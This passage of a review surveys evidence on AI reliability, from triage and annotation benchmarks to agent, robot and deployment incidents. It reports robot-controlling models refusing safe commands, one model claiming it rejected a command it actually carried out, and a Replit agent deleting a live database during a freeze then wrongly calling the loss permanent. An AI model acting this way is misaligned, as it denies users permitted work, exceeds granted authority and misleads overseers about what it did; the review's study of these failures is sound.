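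OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect how people use the product. A spokesperson said the product is designed for follow-up questions that add context (Advisory Board, 2026), but the test prompts didn't allow clarifying questions and limited the answer to one of four letters.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the 52% more closely in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. It comes from only four of the 60 cases, the only ones for which the emergency department is the sole accepted answer. These four cover two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, each with and without test results. Each case had 16 versions, which gave 64 responses in total, and 33 of these were under-triaged. The figure is therefore weak evidence about emergencies in general. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four cases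 in their basic versions, which leave out the added details.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the basic versions of all 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They changed the format but kept the medical facts the same.

| Format | Answers in the accepted range, all 60 cases | Under-triage, the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 17% |
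| Message in a patient's style, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Message in a patient's style, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 21% |

ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same 60 cases. The 50% in the second row is partly due to the scale. Every free answer that counted as under-triage had told the patient to get care the same day, but the scale has no such level, so the graders recorded it as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many free answers also told patients to go to hospital if a further check showed something worrying, and a single-message test can't score that conditional advice.

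Letting a model answer freely can also improve its accuracy. In a separate experiment with a newly written asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care, the correct answer, in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 correct runs to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Because the effect of the format depends on the model and the case, an operator can learn a system's error rate only by testing it in the format it will use.

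The reply shows that the 52% is fragile, but it doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test because it wasn't available in their region. Its results also still show a real weakness in the other models. With the original prompt, all eight of their under-triaged responses were to the same case, an asthma attack described only by its symptoms and history.

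Another triage test, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found lower error rates for questions about breathing problems, but under-triage was still more common in high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its 150 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Among each model's 50 responses to high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. Over-triage was between 5% and 7% for all three. With only 50 high-risk responses, ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%.

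### When the experts disagree

Doctors don't always agree on the right level of urgency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to review a sample of the models' free answers that deliberately included difficult ones. For 15 disputed answers, they also asked which level of care the physician would have chosen. That choice fell within the answer key's accepted range only six times, so a model that matched this physician would have been marked wrong on the other nine.

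For some tasks, then, no labeller can score close to 100%. Fang and colleagues argue that expecting near-perfect agreement from a model is unrealistic if trained people agree only moderately. They recommend deciding in advance how much agreement the purpose requires. In their example, four annotators with PhD-level expertise rated how specific students' goals were. The annotators' agreement score was above 0.85, so Fang and colleagues expect a model to do about as well.

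Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to calculate how much of a model's error is the fault of the task. They used four education datasets with ordered categories, such as ratings of how grammatical a sentence is. Two graduate students labelled a small sample with the same instructions as the models. If the people's error rate is h and the model's is m, the part they attribute to the task is

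task error = m · h / (h + m)

Xu and colleagues apply this separately to near misses, where the label is one step off, and to larger errors. GPT-5 made fewer errors than the much older GPT-3.5 on all four tasks, but the task error differed between the two models by less than one percentage point on each. They conclude that better models and prompts remove the model's own errors but not those caused by ambiguity.

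The formula can't establish this, because it uses only the two error rates and ignores whether people and models fail on the same items. If people are wrong 30% of the time and a model 1%, the formula attributes 97% of the model's errors to the task, even if all of them are on items that people find easy. Comparing errors item by item, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera did between models, would give better evidence. Xu and colleagues' distinction between near misses and larger errors is still useful, because confusing neighboring levels on a triage scale is usually less dangerous than telling an emergency patient to stay at home.

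Comparing how consistent models and people are can also be unfair. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera discuss an earlier study that repeated the same labelling tasks over several months and found that most models' labels varied more than crowd workers' did. But the study compared several models with a single pool of workers, and different pools might also have disagreed with each other. The two researchers propose comparing several models with several groups of coders, some trained in person and others working only from written instructions.

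Such a comparison could also show whether different people make the same mistakes as often as different models do. If people's mistakes overlap less, five people could catch errors that five equally accurate models would all make.

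## Simulated tasks and machines directed by models

When a model acts on its own answer, a mistake can cause a wrong refund, corrupt a file or make a robot move too fast near a person. Researchers mostly study such mistakes in simulations, where they can repeat a task many times without anyone losing money or getting hurt.

### Agents that repeat the same job

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that remained after the audit of its answer keys, and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps.

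Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then tried five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as data formats and the names of tool settings. They divided the agent's accuracy under each kind of change by its normal accuracy and capped the result at 1, so a score of 1 means the change didn't lower accuracy. The agents also rated their own confidence after finishing, and another language model searched the records of their work for broken rules.

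For the repeated runs, they used the outcome-consistency formula given earlier, which averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs end the same way, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Suppose an agent always solves 20 of the 26 airline tasks and solves the other six in four runs out of five. It succeeds in 95% of its runs, but its outcome consistency is only (20 + 6 · 0.36)/26, or 0.85. Using only five runs also raises the scores slightly. An agent that fails each task 10% of the time would score about 0.64 over many runs, but 0.71 on average over five.

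Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely, especially on GAIA.

Most agents scored close to the maximum even when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the instructions lowered scores more, by an amount that varied between models. This is a problem for a help desk, where tools fail only occasionally but customers phrase the same request in many ways.

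Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. A new agent may therefore estimate its overall success rate on GAIA quite well and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong.

Recent models also broke the airline's rules much less often. The rules covered unauthorized changes, transaction amounts, identity checks and customers' attempts to get around company policy. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for all models, while severe violations were rare. A language model judged the violations, so its mistakes affect these counts.

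### Why the overall reliability score rose so little

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall score rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The result depends partly on how they define the score, which averages consistency, robustness and the quality of the confidence ratings. They leave out rule violations because an average could hide a rare disaster.

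Getting the same result each time counts for only a third of the consistency score, and so a ninth of the overall score. The rest of the consistency score measures whether the agent takes the same steps and uses the same resources. An auditor may care about this, but a customer who gets the right refund either way won't. Most models' scores for robustness to tool faults were also near the maximum, so they had little room to improve.

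Outcome consistency can fall when an agent gets better. An agent that always fails a task scores 1 on it, but if it learns to solve the task half the time, its score drops to 0. This may help explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different explanation, which could also be true, that large models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more. The small rise in the score suggests that the newest agents' remaining failures are still hard to predict, but it doesn't mean that these agents fail as often as those of 2024.

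The sample is small, too, with only 26 airline tasks, so a single task changes a model's accuracy by almost four points. Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold might have changed the results. The Princeton team warns in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* that an agent may be reliable on one kind of task and struggle on the other, so an operator can't assume that a good score on open-ended research carries over to customer service.

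### Documents that change while a model edits them

An agent that maintains records can do damage that nobody notices at the time. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this damage with pairs of edits in which the second edit reverses the first. In one pair, the model splits a charity's ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order in a new session. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger, so the original serves as the answer key.

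A program compares the content of the two versions, using different rules for each type of document. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers the score a lot. The test covers 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation. It uses real documents of a few thousand tokens, each with a set of related but irrelevant files. In the main experiment, 19 models each made ten round trips, or 20 edits, and nobody corrected their mistakes along the way.

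| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 was about half. Most of the loss came from drops of at least ten points in a single round trip rather than from steady decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such drop in 62% of its runs.

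The losses were also concentrated in certain runs. GPT-5.4 had a large loss on the first round trip in 13.9% of its runs. If every later round trip had carried the same risk, 78% of the runs would have had a large loss by the end, but only 55% did. Some documents or edits are therefore probably much riskier than others. The type of document certainly mattered. Seventeen of the 19 models edited Python code with almost no loss, whereas even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a score of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. A model's success at programming therefore doesn't show that it can edit a ledger reliably.

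In weaker models, most of the loss was missing content. The strongest models mostly kept the content but introduced errors into it, which are harder to spot. For example, an accountant who notices a missing page may still overlook one changed amount.

Longer documents lowered the final score, which for GPT-5.4 was 91.4% with documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% with those of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files raised its score in the main experiment from 71.5% to 77.8%. Giving it tools to run code and edit files lowered the score to 68.3%, but Laban and colleagues used basic tools and say that better ones might help. In a longer experiment, the score fell below 60% after 100 edits.

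The test is harsher than most office work in some ways. Half of the measured edits are exact reversals of earlier edits, which few people ask for. Careful office workers would also keep the original and compare the two versions. In other ways the test is lenient, because it can miss mistakes that the reverse edit repairs. If the model puts a travel expense in the file for food, merging the files by date may still restore the ledger perfectly, so the test would not detect the misclassification.

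The scores are improving quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, kept 71.5%. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.4, so the exact losses are probably out of date. Newer models may still do most of their damage in a few large failures, since large losses made up more than 80% of the damage in every model tested, weak or strong.

### Summaries that change a decision

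Companies often have one model summarize a document and another make a decision from the summary. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested such a chain on 300 sections of quarterly filings and 297 earnings call transcripts from large American companies. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read each document and judged whether the outlook was bearish, neutral or bullish.

The label sometimes changed even without a summary. When the model read the same document twice, its answers differed about 16% of the time for filings and 15% for calls. Lee and colleagues therefore averaged three readings before choosing a label. Even with averaging, a new set of readings changed the label for 11.0% of the filings and 8.8% of the calls.

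They then had GPT-5.4-mini shorten each document to about 4% of its length.

| What the deciding model read | Labels changed, filings | Labels changed, calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| A plain summary | 33.0% | 23.9% |
| A summary that had to keep the context | 21.3% | 22.2% |

Summarizing therefore added 22 percentage points for filings and 15 for calls. When Claude Haiku 4.5 made the decisions instead, plain summaries changed 29.9% of the labels for filings and 25.9% for calls, so the effect isn't limited to one deciding model.

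Part of the problem was that the summaries, even when accurate, kept the headline results and dropped the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. Such context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context back, the original label returned in 37% of the changed cases. Adding random or routine facts restored it in only 16% to 19%, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the improvement. The choice of summarizer also mattered, since summaries of the same document by two models led to the same label only about three quarters of the time.

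Lee and colleagues had no reference labels and compared each decision only with the one the same model made from the full document, so a changed label isn't necessarily a worse one. They do offer some evidence from a commercial product that forecasts share returns, measuring how well its forecasts ranked companies by their actual returns in the next quarter. From the relative changes they report, this measure was about 12.5% worse with plain summaries than with full documents. It was 8.3% better with a more careful method, which compares several summaries and checks their disagreements against the source. They give no absolute figures, so the forecasts could have been good or barely better than chance.

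*AI Financial Advice* (2026) also finds that most of the variation can come from an intermediate text. Its system writes investment advice and then translates it into recommended amounts. The researchers ran the whole process five times for each person, then repeated only the translation. Most of the variation came from writing new advice, although the request was identical each time. A company that checks only the last step would miss this variation.

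### A humanoid robot with five safety rules

When a model directs a robot, refusing a safe command is a failure as well as obeying a dangerous one. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, measured both. Their system gives a model a person's commands, lets it read the sensors of a humanoid robot, and lets it choose the robot's actions. The model has to follow five rules:

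- Stop if the camera is disconnected.
- Move at no more than 30% of full speed if a person is within one meter.
- Don't move at all if a person is within half a meter.
- Sit down if the battery falls below 15%.
- Stay inside the workspace.

In the main experiment, the researchers sent the models 100 scripted commands per session and invented the sensor readings instead of using a robot. The script included attempts to persuade the model to abandon the rules. Each model completed five sessions with the full conversation history and five with only the last 20 messages and a short summary of the rest.

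| Model | Rules broken in 500 commands, full history | Rules broken, short history | Other problems per session, full history | Other problems, short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 | 40.6 | 22.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 30.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 | 78.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 156 | 51 | Near 100 | Near 100 |

The other problems were needless refusals and skipped sensor checks. In each session, the correct response to 17 of the commands was to move at no more than 30% speed. Gemini broke no rules with the full history, but it responded correctly to fewer than two of the 17 on average and refused the rest. Claude never responded correctly to these commands in three of its sessions, but did so 13 to 15 times in each of the other two. An operator who watched only one session could therefore badly misjudge how useful the robot would be.

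Long histories made the models less careful. Once the battery was low, Claude sometimes stopped checking the camera and the distance to people for up to 15 commands in a row, and Gemini for up to 12. This did no harm, because the low battery already made refusing to move correct. GPT-4o-mini sometimes kept refusing commands as though the camera were off for up to eight turns after it had been reconnected.

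Shortening the history reduced these problems in all three commercial models. Bajrami and colleagues also report that it nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's rule violations, but chance could easily account for the difference, because with the full history three of its sessions had no violations and one had 13. When the researchers repeated the test in a physics simulation of the robot, shortening the history slightly reduced GPT-4o-mini's violations, from 34 to 29.

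The model's replies did not reliably match its actions. In one case, the operator asked for 50% speed when a person was 0.6 meters away. GPT-4o-mini moved the robot at that speed but replied that it had rejected the command. A supervisor who read the replies would have thought the rule was working. In an early run, Gemini left the robot unresponsive by calling the stop command hundreds of times without finishing its turn, and the researchers had to limit each turn to 20 calls.

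In the physics simulation, Claude and Gemini broke no rules. A larger version of Qwen3 also broke none, but it did this by refusing 62% of commands outright, so a ranking based only on broken rules would have tied it for first place.

Accuracy aside, the models were too slow for emergencies. The commercial models typically took four to six seconds per command, long enough for a person walking at one meter per second to cover four to six meters. A certified protective stop reacts within milliseconds. Bajrami and colleagues therefore recommend that fixed programs on the robot enforce the clear-cut rules. A more accurate model wouldn't change this conclusion unless it was also hundreds of times faster.

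### Gates that block too much or too little

A robot can also run a safety check before it starts on a command. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents one such check, called SafeGate. A language model lists the hazards a command might create, given the action, the surroundings and the person the robot serves. The system matches these hazards to human-written safety templates. A fixed set of rules then accepts the command, rejects it, or defers it and asks a person for missing information.

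The study compared SafeGate with two models working alone and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, which check commands against formal constraints and can't defer. SafeGate and both earlier systems used GPT-4o. The benchmark had 230 household and assistance tasks, of which 100 were unsafe and 83 were safe. Most of the others were ambiguous, so the right response was to ask.

| System | Unsafe tasks accepted | Safe tasks accepted | Safe tasks deferred | Ambiguous tasks deferred |
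|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0% | 12.0% | 79.5% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 26% | 85.5% | – | – |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 74.7% | – | – |

GPT-4o and Gemini accepted no unsafe requests, but they also delayed many ordinary ones, such as fetching a towel from a shelf. A household that gave its robot 50 routine commands a day would get about 24 needless questions from GPT-4o and two or three from SafeGate. People asked that many questions may start approving everything without reading it.

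SafeGate looks much better than the other four, but it did badly on the ambiguous tasks, deciding without asking in over 70% of them. GPT-4o asked in more than 90%. Asking is the safe choice when a robot doesn't know what is in the bottle it is about to bring someone. The 0% for unsafe tasks doesn't include these cases. Obi and colleagues say that SafeGate's deferrals need further work.

The same researchers wrote both SafeGate and the benchmark, which may have made the tasks match SafeGate's hazard categories better than real commands would. In a further test with 30 simulated scenes, SafeGate blocked every dangerous task and RoboGuard let 28 through. Because all 30 scenes were dangerous, a gate that blocked everything would have done just as well as SafeGate.

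### Recognizing a hazard without acting on it

A model may identify a danger correctly and still carry on. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examined this with a simulated robot arm and five models from 2024. Ten of its 23 tasks contain a hazard that the robot can deal with, such as a power strip next to a plant that needs watering. Five have a goal that is itself unsafe, such as cutting a battery with a knife, and the other eight have no hazard. Each model attempted each task 100 times, with the objects in different positions.

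Zhang and colleagues average missed hazards and false alarms over all 23 tasks. A model can miss a hazard only in the 15 tasks that have one, and can raise a false alarm only in the other eight, so the rates within those groups are higher:

| Model | Hazards missed | False alarms | Missing or unusable labels, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 46% | Under 0.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 15% | 0% |
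| Qwen2-VL 7B | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 2% | 0.3% | 31% |
| InternVL 2.5 4B | 0% | 0% | 99% |

The last two rows show how a low error rate can mislead. InternVL missed no hazards and raised no false alarms because it almost never gave a usable label. Unusable labels may also partly explain Qwen2-VL 72B's good figures.

The labels were also a surprisingly poor guide to what the robot did. In one task, the robot had to cut fruit near a person's hand, and it could ask for help first. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-VL 72B recognized the danger to the person in all 100 attempts, but neither ever asked for help, and every attempt ended in an unsafe state. GPT-4o also recognized the danger every time, but it asked for help in 88 attempts and finished the job safely in 80. When GPT-4o had to light a candle with nothing flammable nearby, it falsely predicted a fire hazard in 88 of 100 attempts,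 but it lit the candle every time.

Some plans failed to remove a hazard that the model had recognized. In one version of the watering task, GPT-4o mini always identified the electrical danger, but in 52 of 100 attempts its plan had the robot put the power strip somewhere safe without first picking it up. All 52 ended unsafely, and in 32 of them the robot watered the plant anyway.

Making the physical work easier could make the outcome less safe. When the handle was easier to grasp, GPT-4o mini watered the plant in 100% of attempts instead of 64%, but the share of safe successes fell from 36% to zero. Warnings in the instructions also had mixed effects. On four hazardous tasks, a prompt that stressed the danger raised the share of GPT-4o's attempts that ended in a safe state from 66% to 73%, but cut the share in which the robot also did its job from 59% to 21%.

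These models are so old that their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment is still a good reason to score a robot's actions separately from its hazard labels, because testing only hazard classification would have missed the worst failures.

### From a simulation to a workplace

Test designers put hazards into their scripts on purpose, so the failure rates apply to dangerous moments, not to an ordinary working day. A simulation can help to measure these rates, but to estimate accidents, an operator also needs to know how often such moments arise. The operator can learn this only by observing the workplace. Suppose a robot receives 1,000 commands a day, 1% of them come when a person is too close, and the model breaks the speed rule in 2% of those cases. It will then break the rule about once every five days. If people come too close ten times as often, it will break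 the rule about twice a day.

A system can get a perfect test score and still have a dangerous failure rate. SafeGate accepted none of 100 unsafe tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Gemini broke no rules in 500 commands when it had the full history. Even with 500 independent trials, the true rate could still have been 0.6% per command, and this evidence is weaker because the trials were five repetitions of the same 100 commands, many of which didn't test any rule. Running the same script again would show how much the model varies but wouldn't cover situations that the script's writers hadn't thought of.

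The simulated world is also simpler than the real one. In Zhang and colleagues' tasks, spilled water causes no short circuit, and the safety score depends only on how the scene looks at the end. A robot could endanger someone halfway through a task and still count as safe if it put everything right afterwards. Their trials on real robots used a disconnected power strip and a prop knife for safety, so they provide little evidence about injuries. Bajrami and colleagues added some measurement error to their sensor readings. In three of the commercial models' 61 violations, the sensor put the person at a permitted distance when the person was actually too close. Better reasoning by the model would not prevent such errors, and a workplace has many more sources of them, such as dirty lenses, slippery floors and people who move unexpectedly. The team reports a single check of one rule on the physical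 humanoid, which correctly stayed still when someone disconnected the camera.

People can make a model's errors more or less harmful in real use than in simulation. A colleague may notice a strange figure in the ledger before anyone pays it, or a worker may learn to keep away from a robot that moves oddly. But people may also stop checking a system that has worked well for months, and none of these experiments lasts long enough for that to happen.

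## Incidents and records from deployed systems

People can lose money, jobs or data when a model deployed by a company or government makes mistakes. Most public evidence of these mistakes comes from incident reports, which people write because something has gone badly wrong. A few organizations also keep systematic records that include the model's right answers as well as its wrong ones.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

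In early April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, libraries and museums. The grantees sued, and McMahon (2026) ruled the cancellations unconstitutional in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The ruling is unusually informative about a model's mistakes because it quotes the prompt and the sworn testimony of the people who used the model's answers.

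NEH staff had begun by rating how much each grant made since January 2021 involved subjects that the president had ordered agencies to stop funding, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The possible ratings were low, medium, high and not applicable. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office created that year. Both were in their twenties, and neither had experience in government or in reviewing grants.

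Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated not applicable. He pasted short project descriptions into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications. The spreadsheet of these queries has 1,162 rows.

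Some of the answers were wrong on any reading of the question. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes, and it added the tag "#DEI" to a summary that mentioned nothing related to DEI. It also linked a plan to digitize old books with movable flaps to "inclusivity". Rogelberg (2026) reports in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC* that ChatGPT also flagged a museum's new air conditioning.

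Other answers depend on how one reads the question. A project to digitize African-American newspapers arguably does "relate at all" to diversity, and a model that takes those words literally will answer yes. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, testified that this grant did not involve DEI. In such cases the problem is at least partly Fox's question, and a better model might have given the same answer.

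Staff had already cleared these grants, so probably few of them were about DEI, which also made many false alarms likely. McMahon suggests another cause, that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the user wanted reasons to cancel grants. This is possible, but the ruling cites no test of it. Someone could test it by sending the same descriptions with a differently worded question and counting how many labels change.

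ChatGPT's role was formally only advisory. Fox merged its answers with the staff ratings into lists of grants to cancel, and gave the lists to McDonald without telling him where the explanations came from. McDonald noticed that some explanations made no sense, and on 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project when the explanation showed no link to DEI. He added that the decision was Fox's, and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then sent the notices under McDonald's name. McDonald had found errors in the model's output but had no power to act on them.

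Better labels would probably have saved few of the grants. The lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years were kept, so DOGE cancelled roughly 97% of the Biden-era grants. Another NEH official testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they also wanted to cancel grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. One version of the notice cited the president's agenda and didn't mention DEI. The labels seem to have hardly affected the decision and to have served mainly as written reasons for it.

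Several grantees said they had taken leave from their jobs or turned down other work because of the grants, and one lost a fellowship that depended on the money. Later in 2025 the court suspended the cancellations and barred the government from committing the funds elsewhere while the case continued. The final ruling came in May 2026, after some of the planned research periods had ended.

### Contracts marked "munchable"

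DOGE also used AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans. ProPublica reported in 2025 that a DOGE engineer with no background in health care or government had quickly built a tool to find contracts the department could do without. The tool labelled these contracts "munchable".

A language model first extracted basic facts from each contract, such as its value, and then judged whether the contract was munchable. In both passes, it received only the first 10,000 characters, or a few pages. According to ProPublica, the prompt also did not define key terms, such as "core medical/benefits" and "necessary" as applied to consultants.

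The clearest errors were in the first pass, when the tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. An independent check would have been easy because contract values are on record. Even without the records, the engineer might have noticed that these contracts all had the same value and together came to more than $34 billion.

The "munchable" labels are harder to score because the prompt defined the category so vaguely that two careful officials could have disagreed about many contracts. The tool used cheap models that were already outdated in 2025. A current model would probably extract the values more accurately, but it would still miss a clause on page 40 if it received only the first few pages.

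The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts, so by then the department had cancelled at most a third of those flagged. The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, acknowledged errors but said that VA staff later corrected them. The count is consistent with his account but doesn't prove it, because the department may have kept contracts for other reasons or not reached them yet.

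According to ProPublica, at least one of the contracts that the tool flagged and the department then cancelled was for maintaining a gene sequencer. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that such devices help researchers develop cancer treatments. It isn't clear how much the tool's label contributed to the decision to cancel, or whether the cancellation harmed any patients. The number of cancellations is also disputed, because the department's lists omitted dozens of contracts and contained significant errors.

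### Recruits sent on the wrong course

In autumn 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an AI tool to sort résumés as it tried to hire 10,000 people by the end of the year. Recruits who were already law enforcement officers could take a four-week online course. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* reports, citing two unnamed sources who spoke to NBC News, that the tool classified applicants with no law enforcement experience as experienced officers, and that many recruits went to field offices without proper training.

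The tool's labelling of beginners as experienced put people with too little training into law enforcement work. The opposite mistake would have been much less serious, because an experienced officer would only have sat through some unnecessary lessons. ICE could have made the first mistake less likely by treating every doubtful résumé as a beginner's and confirming previous employment before assigning anyone to the short course.

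Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training* reports that the number of undertrained officers is unknown. If 8,000 of the 10,000 recruits had no police experience and the tool misclassified only 2% of them, it would still have sent 160 people to the wrong training course. It is also unclear whether the tool was a language model, so the case is better evidence about acting on unchecked labels than about how often language models mislabel résumés.

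### A deleted database

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, the company of entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was trying the agent out. Replit's service lets people build software by describing what they want. Lemkin complained that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes at the time (Fortune, 2025).

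Agents broke rules in similar ways in simulations, but this agent had real permissions. The delete command ran, so the freeze was presumably only an instruction to the model, and the agent's account could still delete the database. Lemkin had delegated much more authority than he thought. A restriction in the database software would have stopped the command whatever text the model produced.

The agent then made a second mistake by telling Lemkin that the deletion could not be undone. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses changes to the database. If that feature worked as described, the agent had misclassified a reversible deletion as permanent. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. A user who relies on an agent's account of the damage may give up on data that a backup could restore.

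The false impression remains in at least one public record. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, calls the data loss permanent. Researchers who use such entries to count incidents by severity would probably classify this one as more serious than it was.

News reports also gave much space to the agent's explanation. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent's statement that it "made a catastrophic error in judgment". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer from the conversation so far, which may not match what led to the command. A log of the commands and the text before them would be much better evidence. Replit's chief executive apologized for the incident,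 but most of the public account comes from one customer's social media posts.

### The missing denominator

None of these cases gives an error rate, because an error rate needs a denominator, the total number of decisions the system made. The number of public reports depends on three things:

reports = N · e · r

Here N is the number of decisions, e is the error rate and r is the share of errors that become public. Outsiders usually know only the number of reports, which is compatible with almost any error rate. The figures below are invented:

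| Decisions made | Share of errors that become public | Error rate implied by ten reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 100% | 0.0001% |

For the same reason, a rising number of incidents doesn't show that models are getting worse. If companies halve the error rate but let models make three times as many decisions, the number of errors goes up by half.

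Incidents are difficult to count even when the facts are public. The AI Incident Database, which collects news stories about AI failures, groups five reports of the Replit deletion under one incident, so anyone who counted reports would count the deletion five times.

The share r also varies widely, because a deleted database gets news coverage and a wrong label that a clerk corrects the same afternoon leaves no public record. If VA staff did correct hundreds of the tool's labels, those corrections are the best available evidence on whether human review worked, but nobody outside the department can count them.

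People can also report an AI error only if they know that AI was involved. In the humanities case, the government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record, and none mentioned generative AI. The evidence about ChatGPT emerged only after the judge ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. At the VA, the tool's role became public because reporters obtained its code. Public agencies that get sued or have leaks are therefore probably overrepresented among known cases. A private firm that uses a model to reject job applicants may never have to explain how it chose.

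The humanities case comes closest to providing a denominator for an error rate, because the number of queries is known. ACLS, a federation of scholarly societies and one of the plaintiffs, has published depositions and other exhibits from the case. With the full spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers, a few historians could label a random sample of the grants and estimate how often ChatGPT wrongly labeled a grant as DEI and how often it missed one. They would first have to agree on a definition of DEI, which Fox never did. The examples in the ruling can't replace such a sample, because lawyers and judges pick examples to make a point.

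Incidents are still worth studying because they reveal problems that test designers tend to leave out. In the tests of agents and robots, researchers fix the permissions in advance and score what the model does. They don't usually include a manager who overrules the person checking the labels, or a user who is mistaken about what the agent is allowed to delete. Incidents also show the consequences of a mistake, whereas a test records only the mistake itself. For example, a scholar might arrange a year's leave around a grant after a model wrongly answers yes about it.

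### Asking chatbots the same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started a record from which error rates can be calculated. It asks leading models the same set of questions every day, and staff then assess the answers, according to its *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026 and covers ten weeks and 22 questions. Some questions ask for simple facts, and others are about contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber.

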